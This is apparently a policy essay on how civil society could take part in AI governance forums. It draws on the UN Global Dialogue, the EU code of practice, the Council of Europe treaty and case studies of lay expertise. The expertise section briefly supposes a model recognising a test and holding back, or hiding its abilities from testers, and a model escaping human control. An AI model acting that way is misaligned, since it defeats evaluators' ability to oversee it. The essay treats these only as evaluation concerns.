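The Dialogue does have some things the summits lack. Organisations knew its basic rules more than ten months before the first session. Four UN offices share the secretariat, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. However, the resolution gives them no new money and leaves travel support to voluntary donors, whose contributions the UN must make public.

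CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* adds that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. A worker dismissed by an algorithm, for example, would have needed an organisation to register her.

### Who spoke in Geneva

The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* sets out the co-chairs' plan for the meeting. While ministers make their statements, other participants may only "follow the discussion". A separate plenary brings the groups together. People who sign up in advance can speak at four thematic sessions, each co-chaired by one person from a government and one from outside government.

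The timetable changed before the meeting. Government statements grew from 2.5 hours in the draft to 3.5 in the programme in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, while mixed plenaries shrank from four hours to 2.5. The thematic sessions grew from two hours each to three, so outsiders lost time in the plenaries but gained some in these smaller sessions.

The programme listed six speakers for the first mixed plenary: a Nigerian minister, the head of the UN's university, the founders of two AI organisations, a Chinese professor and the president of an American business association. None came from a trade union or a human rights organisation. Rights groups did appear on the thematic panels. One of them, Derechos Digitales from Latin America, shared a panel with Google.

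An automatic transcript of the session on social and economic effects, the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, shows that after the last panel the chairs called 23 speakers from a single list of governments and others. Twelve of the 14 national governments called spoke. The transcript records only two of the seven universities, companies and other non-governmental organisations speaking: Diversa, an Ecuadorian group, and a researcher from the Council on Foreign Relations. The environmental organisation WWF was among those that apparently did not answer.

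The sample covers the end of one session, which overran by 15 minutes, so some people may have left. Poor communication may also be to blame, since civil society groups later asked the secretariat to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list. Even with a shared list, a diplomat based in Geneva can wait all afternoon more easily than a visitor with other meetings that week.

In ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a legal organisation that supports civil society, welcomed the Dialogue for bringing governments, companies and civil society into the same room to discuss AI. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting the day after the Dialogue, several organisations complained that they had had no chance to engage, and some described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". These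 accounts can both be accurate, since participants can spend two days in the same room and exchange only prepared statements. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador acknowledged at the same meeting that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

### What the five coalitions asked for

On 31 July 2026, five civil society coalitions published their recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. They thanked the co-chairs but wrote that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage directly with each other.

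Most of the coalitions' nine procedural requests concern access. They want help with visas, more online and regional consultations, plenary speaking roles for civil society organisations from developing countries, and a way to contribute for people who cannot travel or don't get a chance to speak. They want the secretariat to confirm speakers and announce any change to a panel at least two weeks ahead, and the co-chairs to explain their role better. The remaining requests are for more money for the UN's human rights bodies, closer links with the AI summits, and for the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, which falls about halfway between the two sessions.

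These nine requests are modest, and the secretariat could meet several of them with better emails and earlier planning. None is for a vote, and none mentions the 2027 intergovernmental consultations. A right to read and comment on the drafts in those consultations would probably be worth more than extra speaking time in a plenary.

The coalitions also asked the co-chairs to include in their summary positions such as a precautionary approach to AI and a call for bans on uses like mass biometric surveillance. Precaution and bans are not among the summary's four areas of agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights with an emphasis on children, and the need for cooperation.

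Governments did not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which Global Partners Digital thinks reduces its political weight. But this also meant the co-chairs could include a civil society proposal without approval from 163 delegations. If the text had been negotiated, any government determined to remove the proposal could probably have done so.

### What a summit host could grant

The AI summits have no charter, so participants can easily lose their rights. But a host also has more freedom than a UN co-chair, because no resolution limits what it can offer. It could grant many of the rights found in other forums without anyone else's approval.

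| Right | What a host can grant alone | What needs other governments' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Entry to all sessions that the host runs | Entry to negotiations between governments |
| See drafts | Publication of the host's own drafts | Publication of other governments' amendments |
| Submit papers | A public record, with replies | Nothing |
| Speak | Time with officials before the text is final | Time in the negotiations |
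| Propose text | A promise to consider proposals and put some forward as its own | A direct right to propose amendments |
| Set the agenda | Seats on an advisory group for the programme | A permanent group that later hosts must keep |
| Vote | A say over parts of the programme | A vote on the declaration |

A seat on the agenda group would be the easiest of the stronger rights to copy. Switzerland could appoint 15 or 20 people from unions, rights groups, universities, companies and governments, let each community nominate its own members, and publish the group's advice. The group could meet online. Members would need interpreters, and those from smaller organisations would need some pay for their time, but this would cost little compared with the main event.

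Publishing drafts is more delicate because a host that releases its first version reveals part of its negotiating position, and other governments may become less willing to compromise in public. NETmundial avoided this problem because nobody expected the text to remain private. A host could publish one early draft and negotiate later versions in private.

Any government can also bring outsiders into the negotiations by adding them to its own delegation, as some do at the UN climate talks. A trade unionist on the Brazilian delegation would see the negotiating text and could advise on it. But she would have to follow the delegation's confidentiality rules and could not easily criticise Brazil, so the role suits an expert adviser better than someone trying to hold the government to account.

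Companies can make promises like those made in Seoul without other governments' agreement. A host that invites developers to make new safety commitments could insist that unions and researchers comment on the draft before the companies announce it at the summit. The companies could refuse, but they would lose the publicity of an announcement in front of ministers.

Permanence is the hardest feature of these arrangements to transfer to AI summits. BIAC and TUAC have kept their place at the OECD since 1962 through many changes of government, while each AI summit host decides again who takes part. Switzerland could ask the next host, the United Arab Emirates, to accept a short set of participation rules in advance. Other governments would not have to approve the agreement, but any later host could drop it.

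According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. That is about seven weeks before the Geneva summit, so if Switzerland published a draft declaration in April, governments and civil society from around the world could discuss it in New York, and Swiss officials would still have time to change it.

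## Whether wider participation slows agreement

Publishing drafts and answering comments take time, and a government that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast may feel it doesn't have enough. The argument against wider participation is that AI moves so fast that governments must agree soon, that small groups agree sooner than large ones, and that each extra participant brings more demands, which negotiators satisfy by making the text vaguer. On this view, the core talks should stay small and everyone else should meet elsewhere.

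The number of participants who attend, read drafts and speak is different from the number who must consent to an agreement, and this reasoning mixes up the two. A hundred observers without a veto take up some time, but they cannot stop the talks as a single government with a veto can.

### How soon governments need to agree

The premise about speed is largely right. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, but if they wait until they know more, choices made in the meantime become hard to reverse.

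The dilemma is a reason to act early, but also to learn about AI's effects early, and many of the people who notice those effects first work outside government. The Global Network Initiative therefore starts from the same premise, that AI is changing fast, but concludes the opposite, that this makes outside input essential.

The gaps between summits have grown. Seoul came six and a half months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. A six-week comment period would take up less than a tenth of that last gap, and officials could do other work while it ran.

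Some decisions have to be quick. If a new model turned out to help people make a biological weapon, governments might have only days to respond, and nobody would expect them to consult first. People who test a model shortly before its release can face similar time limits. But when officials spend a year preparing a declaration, they have time to consult.

### Speaking time and vetoes

Suppose a summit divides a six-hour plenary equally among its speakers. With 30 speakers, each gets 12 minutes, enough to make a case and answer a question. With 100, each gets 3 minutes and 36 seconds, about the length of a prepared statement. With 1,000, each gets less than 22 seconds.

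A thousand people cannot hold a discussion in one room, but they do not all have to speak. If they formed nine constituencies, as organisations do at the UN climate talks, each constituency would have 40 minutes in a six-hour discussion. If each person instead sent in two pages, ten officials reading 30 pages an hour could finish all 2,000 pages in a working day. However, a spokesperson may leave out minority views, and officials reading written comments cannot ask follow-up questions.

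Adding governments whose consent is required makes agreement harder than adding observers does. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a clause, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 55% with 30 governments (0.98^30) and 13% with 100 (0.98^100). If 70 campaigners join the 30 governments as observers, the chance stays at 55% unless they change a government's position.

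Real governments follow their allies and trade concessions, so the true fall would probably be less steep. Observers can also affect consent indirectly, since a minister may find it harder to give way on a clause when a campaign group is reporting every concession to voters at home. Still, the decision rule usually matters more than the number of observers. NETmundial received more than 1,000 public comments but adopted its statement in two days because its chairs could proceed over objections. The talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade without a treaty because a few military powers can block one.

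Good evidence suggests that small groups of governments can agree on more. At Bletchley, the full group of countries signed the declaration, and a smaller group of leaders then agreed on a further statement about testing models for safety. But the British government had chosen that smaller group, and its members may have agreed because they already held similar views. In that case, a random group of the same size would have agreed on less.

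### The Oxford proposal for two tracks

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the first Oxford memo, makes the most careful case for a small core. Velasco and colleagues wrote it before the Paris summit, and the preprint they posted in January 2026 still describes Paris as upcoming, so it does not consider how the Paris and New Delhi summits went.

In Track 1 of the memo's two-track model, countries would negotiate the governance of advanced AI. They would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expertise and regulation. The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would bring in more countries to discuss how advanced AI can serve the public and how it may affect society.

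Velasco and colleagues have good reasons for this division. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an agreement that included them and their governments could cover most of the activity that matters. Other countries already have the UN for wider discussions. A narrow subject also makes success more likely, and they cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede that a selective group would lose some legitimacy, and they want the criteria reviewed periodically.

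The memo describes civil society's perspectives as essential but does not list a seat for it in Track 1. Companies get one because they build the systems and would have to carry out much of what the members agreed. That is a sound reason to include them, but it is unrelated to keeping the meeting small. If 16 members can negotiate with half a dozen companies present, adding three or four unions, rights groups or research institutes would not make the meeting unmanageable.

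Track 2 would be a weak substitute for Track 1. A union worried about advanced models replacing its members could raise the subject there, but Velasco and colleagues recommend concentrating any political declaration on Track 1. The members of Track 1 would also set its agenda.

A small core leaves out some governments too. The suggested list has no country from Africa or Latin America and omits Switzerland. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host a summit, so Switzerland could not have bid for 2027 under that list.

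In an April 2026 article, the Global Network Initiative and Indian academics proposed an alternative, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They objected that civil society now speaks on more panels but still has little contact with the people who decide. The article does not specify how many people should join these discussions or who would have to consent to a result, so it mostly leaves unanswered the worry that wider participation slows agreement.

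The two proposals can be combined. A core group of 30 could include five people from civil society who speak and comment on drafts, while only governments make decisions. This would keep the group small without giving anyone a new veto.

### The nuclear security summits

The nuclear security summits are the closest precedent for a core meeting of governments with experts meeting alongside. President Barack Obama started them to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and 47 to 53 countries took part each time. Officials negotiated the joint texts beforehand.

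Experts and campaigners held their own meetings around the nuclear security summits, as did the nuclear industry. In 2014, researchers and non-governmental organisations met at a Nuclear Knowledge Summit in Amsterdam on 20 and 21 March, and leaders met in The Hague on 24 and 25 March. The experts could send recommendations to officials, but the officials had largely finished the communiqué by then.

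The summits produced results. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016. Some countries had started removing their material before the summits began, but a meeting of presidents gave governments a deadline to finish.

Much of this progress did not need every country's consent. Governments brought individual promises to the summits. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and had done so by the 2012 summit. Groups of countries also made joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". In 2014, 35 of the 53 countries promised to build international security guidelines into their national rules. Russia and China did not join them at the time, but could not block the pledge.

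An AI summit could use the same method with any number of observers present. The companies' commitments in Seoul worked this way, since each company bound only itself.

The nuclear summits also show that governments can weaken an agenda on their own. The summits dealt almost entirely with civilian nuclear material, although military stocks made up more than 80% of the world total. Russia stayed away in 2016, and the series ended that year.

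Outside organisations proved useful between nuclear security summits. Two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, checked the national promises from 2010 without having been in the negotiations, and judged about 80% of them complete by the 2012 summit. But no nuclear security summit admitted such groups to its core talks, so nobody can tell whether their presence would have slowed agreement.

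### The EU code of practice

The European Union took nearly the opposite approach when it drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The code explains how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's 2024 AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024, which nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The first round of drafting had nearly 1,400 participants, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025).

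These participants did not have to agree on anything. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants could comment at meetings or send written comments within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting; final text expected in April 2025 |
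| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, planned for 17 February |
| End of March 2025 | Participants' final comments |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| August 2025 | The obligations for developers take effect |

The code came out 69 days after the deadline, and participation explains part of the delay. In February the chairs asked for more time to incorporate the feedback they had received and make the text legally robust (Kroet, 2025, *Drafting of AI code of practice faces at least one month delay*, Euronews). The third draft then appeared 22 days late. Neither a publishers' association nor a lobby group for large technology companies minded, because both preferred a better text to one that arrived on time.

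But the slowest stage was the least open. The experts produced three drafts in less than six months while the whole group was commenting, then took more than three months after the final comments in March to finish the text in private. They may have needed that time to settle the hardest questions. They were also under heavy political pressure, including a letter from the US government criticising the code.

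Fast drafting caused problems for smaller organisations. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the drafting process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier. An organisation with one employee working on the subject struggles to analyse a long draft in two weeks, while a large company can assign a team.

#### Who had access to the drafters

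In addition to the general meetings, developers had meetings closed to everyone else, where they could discuss the code directly with the chairs at each stage. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that they had these meetings because the code is mainly addressed to them.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reported that about 350 other participating organisations could not attend the developers' workshops. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them through an online tool, and the organisers normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and used emojis to react to speakers. The investigation also reported that civil society received one workshop of its own, after the third draft,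 when organisers told it that only minor changes were still possible.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops. The Commission could defend the workshops as necessary, but they gave developers an additional channel.

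The complaints continued until the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that a few leading American companies had been given exclusive access to the latest text. Their opinion piece cites no document for this, though Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.

#### Who diluted the code

The best-documented weakening of the code came from company lobbying rather than from too many participants wanting different things. In papers they submitted to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional for developers. The third draft moved this risk to a list of risks for potential consideration, although civil society groups had been asking for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

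In March 2025, members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were too favourable to the largest companies and reinterpreted a law Parliament had helped write (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025).

The companies had influence because the Commission wanted their signatures. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. A smaller meeting of officials and developers would have left this pressure in place and excluded some of the people resisting it.

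Marcelin and Apraxine report that some large technology companies thought the final version of the code went beyond the law, while civil society groups acknowledged improvements but were still dissatisfied. The code nonetheless contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, safety and security, which makes it far more specific than any AI summit declaration.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

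The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI and kept civil society out of the drafting. Before the drafting, from 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee studied what such a treaty might contain. Civil society observers did take part in all of that committee's meetings and contributed suggestions, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*.

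A new committee took over in 2022 to write the treaty. That September the United States, an observer country, proposed a drafting group limited to possible parties to the treaty. Canada and Britain supported the proposal. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as a business observer, states that the proposal became policy without the committee's formal approval, though the minutes presented it as approved. When the question came up again in January 2023, Slovenia and Austria spoke in favour of drawing on outside expertise. Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the closed group, and the other countries agreed.

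The drafting group sent finished sections to the observers, who could reply in writing and speak at the next plenary, but they had little time to comment. Hoxtell, whose study draws on interviews with people involved in the talks, found that the group's documents were classified, so observers could not show them to their members. Civil society representatives often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments acknowledged them. In July 2023 the representatives sent the committee a letter, published in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), regretting their exclusion.

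The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that the committee admitted five more organisations as observers in October 2023. The committee also scheduled the next drafting session immediately before the plenary to give those outside the drafting group a better chance to be heard.

The committee kept to the timetable it had set by then. It finished the text in March 2024, and ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a closed drafting group can finish on time. But the negotiations had lost several months at the start, for a reason unrelated to civil society. According to Hoxtell, European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 because they did not yet have a mandate from EU governments. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

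The drafting group was not especially small either. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries as the treaty's drafters, 58 parties in all.

Members of this group did most of the weakening of the treaty. The United States would not accept binding rules for private companies, and Canada, Japan and Britain backed it. The final treaty therefore lets each country choose whether and how to apply its obligations to companies. The EU insisted on a national security exemption, which the United States had opposed.

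Civil society wanted neither exception, but it did help secure a requirement to assess AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a passage stating that exempt security activities are expected to respect international human rights law. Government officials confirmed in interviews that civil society's arguments had affected the text. Observers can therefore influence a closed drafting group, though in this case less than they wanted.

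The code took just over nine months from its first meeting, with about 1,000 participants. The treaty took almost two years, from the new committee's first plenary in April 2022 to the finished text. This does not prove that open drafting is faster, because the code filled in the details of an existing law and the experts could write it without every government's approval. A treaty creates obligations for the countries that ratify it, so their negotiators have more reason to argue over the wording.

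### Studies of access and performance

Three cases cannot settle the matter, because they differ in too many ways. Researchers have also compared larger numbers of international organisations.

*Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) covers the formal rules for outsiders' access to 298 bodies in 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010. Access expanded in every region and subject area. Governments opened bodies mainly where they needed outsiders' knowledge or services and where more members were democracies, and less where they worried about national sovereignty.

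In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, some of the same researchers (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) measured the annual growth in the policy output of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. They compared this growth with three features of each organisation: how much it used majority voting, how much authority it gave its own institutions, and how much access it gave outsiders.

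The researchers found that access was associated with better performance in organisations that relied more on majority voting. This suggests that access does not generally slow decisions, since more open organisations would then have produced less. Majority voting also improved performance in its own right.

This result supports the distinction between attending and consenting, but the study measured how much organisations decided, not whether the decisions were ambitious or did any good. Formal rules also do not show who attended or who was heard. Since governments tend to open bodies where they expect outsiders to be useful, access may look more helpful than it would be in a forum they opened reluctantly. The most favourable finding applies least to AI summits, because governments adopt summit declarations by agreement, without majority votes.

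In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall (2017) combined donor governments' ratings of more than 50 international organisations to find what the successful ones had in common. Formal design explained less than he expected. Organisations did better when their staff could make policy without interference from individual governments, and lasting alliances with outside partners, including non-governmental organisations, helped protect that freedom.

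Lall's ratings came from a limited period, so they cannot show whether alliances came before good performance or successful organisations attracted more partners. Donors may also rate an organisation highly because it shares their priorities. An AI summit has no permanent staff for allies to protect, so the finding would be more relevant if the summits acquired a secretariat. Lall was one of many contributors to the Oxford memo, which notes that they do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

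Neither study of performance supports the claim that access by itself slows agreement, and neither gives reason to expect that admitting civil society would speed up a summit. Researchers have used survey experiments to test separately whether admitting civil society would make people more willing to accept the result.

### Confidentiality

Governments may also need to exclude outsiders from a meeting to keep something secret, and this reason would remain even if outsiders took up no time.

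A negotiator is less likely to make a tentative offer, such as a concession on surveillance in return for one on testing, if a campaign group may publish it that evening. Concern about such disclosures was one motive for closing the Council of Europe's drafting group. The United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. Officials also told Hoxtell that leaks had been complicating the talks.

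Closing the group did not keep everything private. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, published an early draft of the treaty and governments' written submissions on it. Governments cannot be sure that every leak comes from civil society, because some officials in each delegation also have a reason to leak documents.

Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards should stay with people who need them, but ministers don't need to read them to agree that companies must fix the weaknesses. Companies may also have commercial secrets. The European Commission tried to protect these by holding its developer workshops under the Chatham House rule, which allows participants to report what they heard but not who said it. The Commission promised minutes to everyone taking part in the code, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them.

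Confidentiality is a weak argument for the Oxford version of a core group, because that group would include companies. If governments can trust a developer's employees with their negotiating positions, they could offer the same terms to a union official or a sociologist. Those terms, like a place on a government's delegation, would suit either of them better than they would suit a watchdog.

A watchdog may be better off outside the negotiations with a guarantee of seeing the drafts later. The host could keep the drafts secret until the summit ended and then publish them with the governments' names removed. Publication would come too late to change the declaration, but anyone could see which commitments negotiators had dropped and at what stage.

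## What counts as expertise

A government may trust an outsider with a confidential draft and still doubt that she can improve it. Talks about cyber attacks or losing control of AI systems depend on technical findings, and most people in civil society have never tested a model.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed 50 times to break into a simulated company network. Someone who has built such tests will ask how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model had, and whether it could have recognised the test and held back. Someone without that experience may take the result as proof of safety, or dismiss it because the company ran the test. Either mistake can end up in a summit declaration. A declaration might make the strict-sounding demand that developers prove their models can never help a hacker, which no test could show.

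People without technical knowledge also take up time. If a minister has an hour with her advisers and ten minutes go on explaining how a model is trained, she has less time for the decision. Advisers without this knowledge may steer the discussion towards harms they already know and away from a danger that is harder to picture. Companies can also mislead them more easily, because they cannot tell a sound technical argument from a merely confident one.

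Taken literally, this objection would exclude most ministers, who could not design the test either. They attend because they have a mandate, and they bring officials who can interpret the results. A union leader could bring a technical adviser too. It is harder to say what she would know that the specialists don't.

### Three kinds of knowledge

An AI model might help criminals shut down hospital computers. Estimating the harm requires technical skill, research on people and institutions, and experience of the effects. Security engineers can test whether the model writes working malicious code. Criminologists and economists study whether gangs would use it, which hospitals they would target and who would pay a ransom. Nurses who have worked through such a shutdown know what happens on a ward when patient records become unavailable.

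Technical testing, social research and frontline experience all have gaps. An engineer's test doesn't show how often people will misuse the model. Social research takes time, so it may describe people using last year's systems. A nurse knows only her own hospital, and she may be wrong about what caused the problems she saw there.

Preventing loss of control over AI is a subject for social scientists as well as technical researchers. Only technical work can establish whether a model hides its abilities from testers, but someone also has to notice the warning signs and be willing to stop a profitable system. Sociologists have studied why organisations ignore warning signs, for example at nuclear plants and in the American space programme.

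### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

Collins and Evans (2002), in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, draw on their experience as sociologists who study scientists to distinguish three levels of expertise. A sociologist new to a field has none. After long contact with its scientists, she may acquire "interactional expertise", enough to hold an interesting conversation with them about their work. "Contributory expertise" is enough to advance the work itself.

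Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In 2006 he and a physicist answered the same questions about the subject, and nine researchers compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell, and two took Collins for the physicist. The test was a version of the Imitation Game, a method described in Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*. The result suggests that an outsider can learn to converse in a technical field without working in it, though few campaigners can spend decades doing so.

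Collins and Evans accept much of the objection. They want specialists to settle specialist questions, and they admit that this rests on a preference for a certain kind of society. But they hold that people can also acquire expertise through experience, without formal qualifications. They also argue that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. On that view, a prize-winning computer scientist who predicts mass unemployment speaks as an ordinary citizen unless she has studied labour markets.

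They also distinguish between the rights that come from expertise and the rights of people with a stake in the outcome. At a summit, testers would decide whether a model had completed an intrusion task, but their skill would give them no extra say over how much risk a country should accept. These two questions are hard to separate in practice, because a threshold for "intolerable" risk, such as the ones companies promised in Seoul, combines a measurement with a judgement about what people should have to put up with.

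Governments already accept some expertise from other fields. Fabiola Gianotti, who is preparing the Geneva summit, is a particle physicist who ran a very large laboratory. Collins and Evans call this "referred expertise". They argue that someone who has contributed to one science understands what contributing to another involves, and can therefore manage it better.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

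In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists at first expected no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, and the scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The government then extended it indefinitely, and about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne published *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), a study based on interviews with the farmers.

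The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. But the hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers could have prevented other mistakes. To test whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the land would reduce contamination, scientists fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. Farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days".

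But farmers' knowledge of sheep would not have exposed the error about soil chemistry. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and had warned the government, whose advisers paid more attention to physics. The most serious mistake was therefore failing to listen to scientists from another discipline.

Many farmers were also partly wrong about the source of the caesium. They suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a history of accidents and secrecy, and some thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl. Scientists insisted that all of it did, because the mix of two forms of caesium matched fresh reactor fuel. They later conceded that only about half came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield.

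Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* reports that a reviewer of a book that included the study was unimpressed and found it hardly surprising that local people struggled with science and distrusted experts. That may be a fair description of the interviews, but sheep farmers could give the warning about the fences without understanding radiation, provided someone asked them.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

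American AIDS activists went further than the farmers and learned the science. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they began with the plan for a particular drug trial and worked back to the biology of the virus and the rules for approving medicines. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, listed all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists.

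AIDS activists also knew from patients that drug trials were not working as researchers thought. To get clean data, researchers often excluded people who had taken other medicines. Some patients lied to get into a trial that might save their lives, or secretly took other drugs once enrolled, so the strict rules made the data less reliable. Activists wanted trials to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines, which some medical researchers already favoured. Several trial designs changed in this direction, and activists gained voting seats on the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

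The activists took time to learn and did not always succeed. A virologist recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute responsible for the trials, thought that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

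Activists also revised some of their demands. In the mid-1980s they had pressed for rapid approval of experimental drugs, and some imported unproven treatments for patients. When no quick cure appeared and the benefits of existing drugs came into dispute, several leading activists moved back towards supporting strict trials because they wanted firmer evidence. Others accused them of losing touch with patients. One study of the movement described a divide between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists.

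The activists had other advantages besides knowledge. Many of their leaders were well-educated, middle-class men, and they could bring more than 1,000 people to a demonstration. Researchers also needed patients to join the trials and follow the rules. An AI developer that tests a model on isolated machines doesn't need such volunteers, so a group of delivery drivers or benefit claimants who taught themselves about AI would have less bargaining power.

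### What 239 environmental decisions show

Writers who favour lay participation often cite farmers and AIDS patients, but examples chosen to support a case are a poor guide to what usually happens. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000) covers a much larger set of cases. Science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency had worried that involving outside groups was leading the agency away from good science. Beierle's team screened more than 1,800 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions, kept 239, and scored each on more than 100 features.

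About two thirds of the cases with enough information to judge the outcome scored high (117 of 172). The overall score combined eight measures, including these five.

| What the team looked for | Cases with evidence | Cases where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants added information | 58 | 49 |
| Participants contributed technical analysis | 70 | 44 |
| Participants had innovative ideas | 35 | 29 |
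| Some participants gained and none lost | 70 | 48 |
| The decision was clearly more cost-effective than a likely alternative | 18 | 9 |

These results support participation less strongly than the overall score suggests. The team had no matching decisions made without the public, so it compared each decision with the alternative implied in the case study, which was often vague. For several measures, it assumed that some public input was better than none, so a case could score well because residents supplied information, whether or not the decision improved. Case study writers may also prefer to write about successes, although Beierle looked for this bias and thought it did not change his main conclusions.

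Participants added no technical analysis in 26 of the 70 cases where the team could tell whether they had. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the agency controlled the agenda of the public meetings, and residents without training or advisers contributed little to the clean-up decisions. Much the same happened at Fort Ord, a contaminated army base in California.

In 85% of the 112 cases where the team could judge, at least some participants had significant technical knowledge, and one energy committee included two physicists. The results therefore provide little evidence about groups without such knowledge. More than 80% of the cases also concerned a single place, such as a park or a polluted site, where residents know things that officials do not. Living near a data centre gives people no comparable knowledge of whether a model running there could escape human control. The study is good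 evidence against the fear that public involvement usually ruins technical decisions, but it does not show that the benefits would extend to frontier AI.

### Asilomar and the genome editing summits

Genetics is a closer comparison to the AI summits because its scientists also held international meetings on a powerful new technology, first with a narrow guest list and later with wider ones. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that people feared the work might create new plagues or alter human evolution. Scientists voluntarily paused some experiments, and in February 1975 Paul Berg and others organised a meeting at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume them.

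The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* reports 153 participants, all invited. Sixteen were journalists, four were lawyers, and the rest were scientists, mostly American molecular biologists. In four days they agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. The US government drew on their work for its guidelines the following year.

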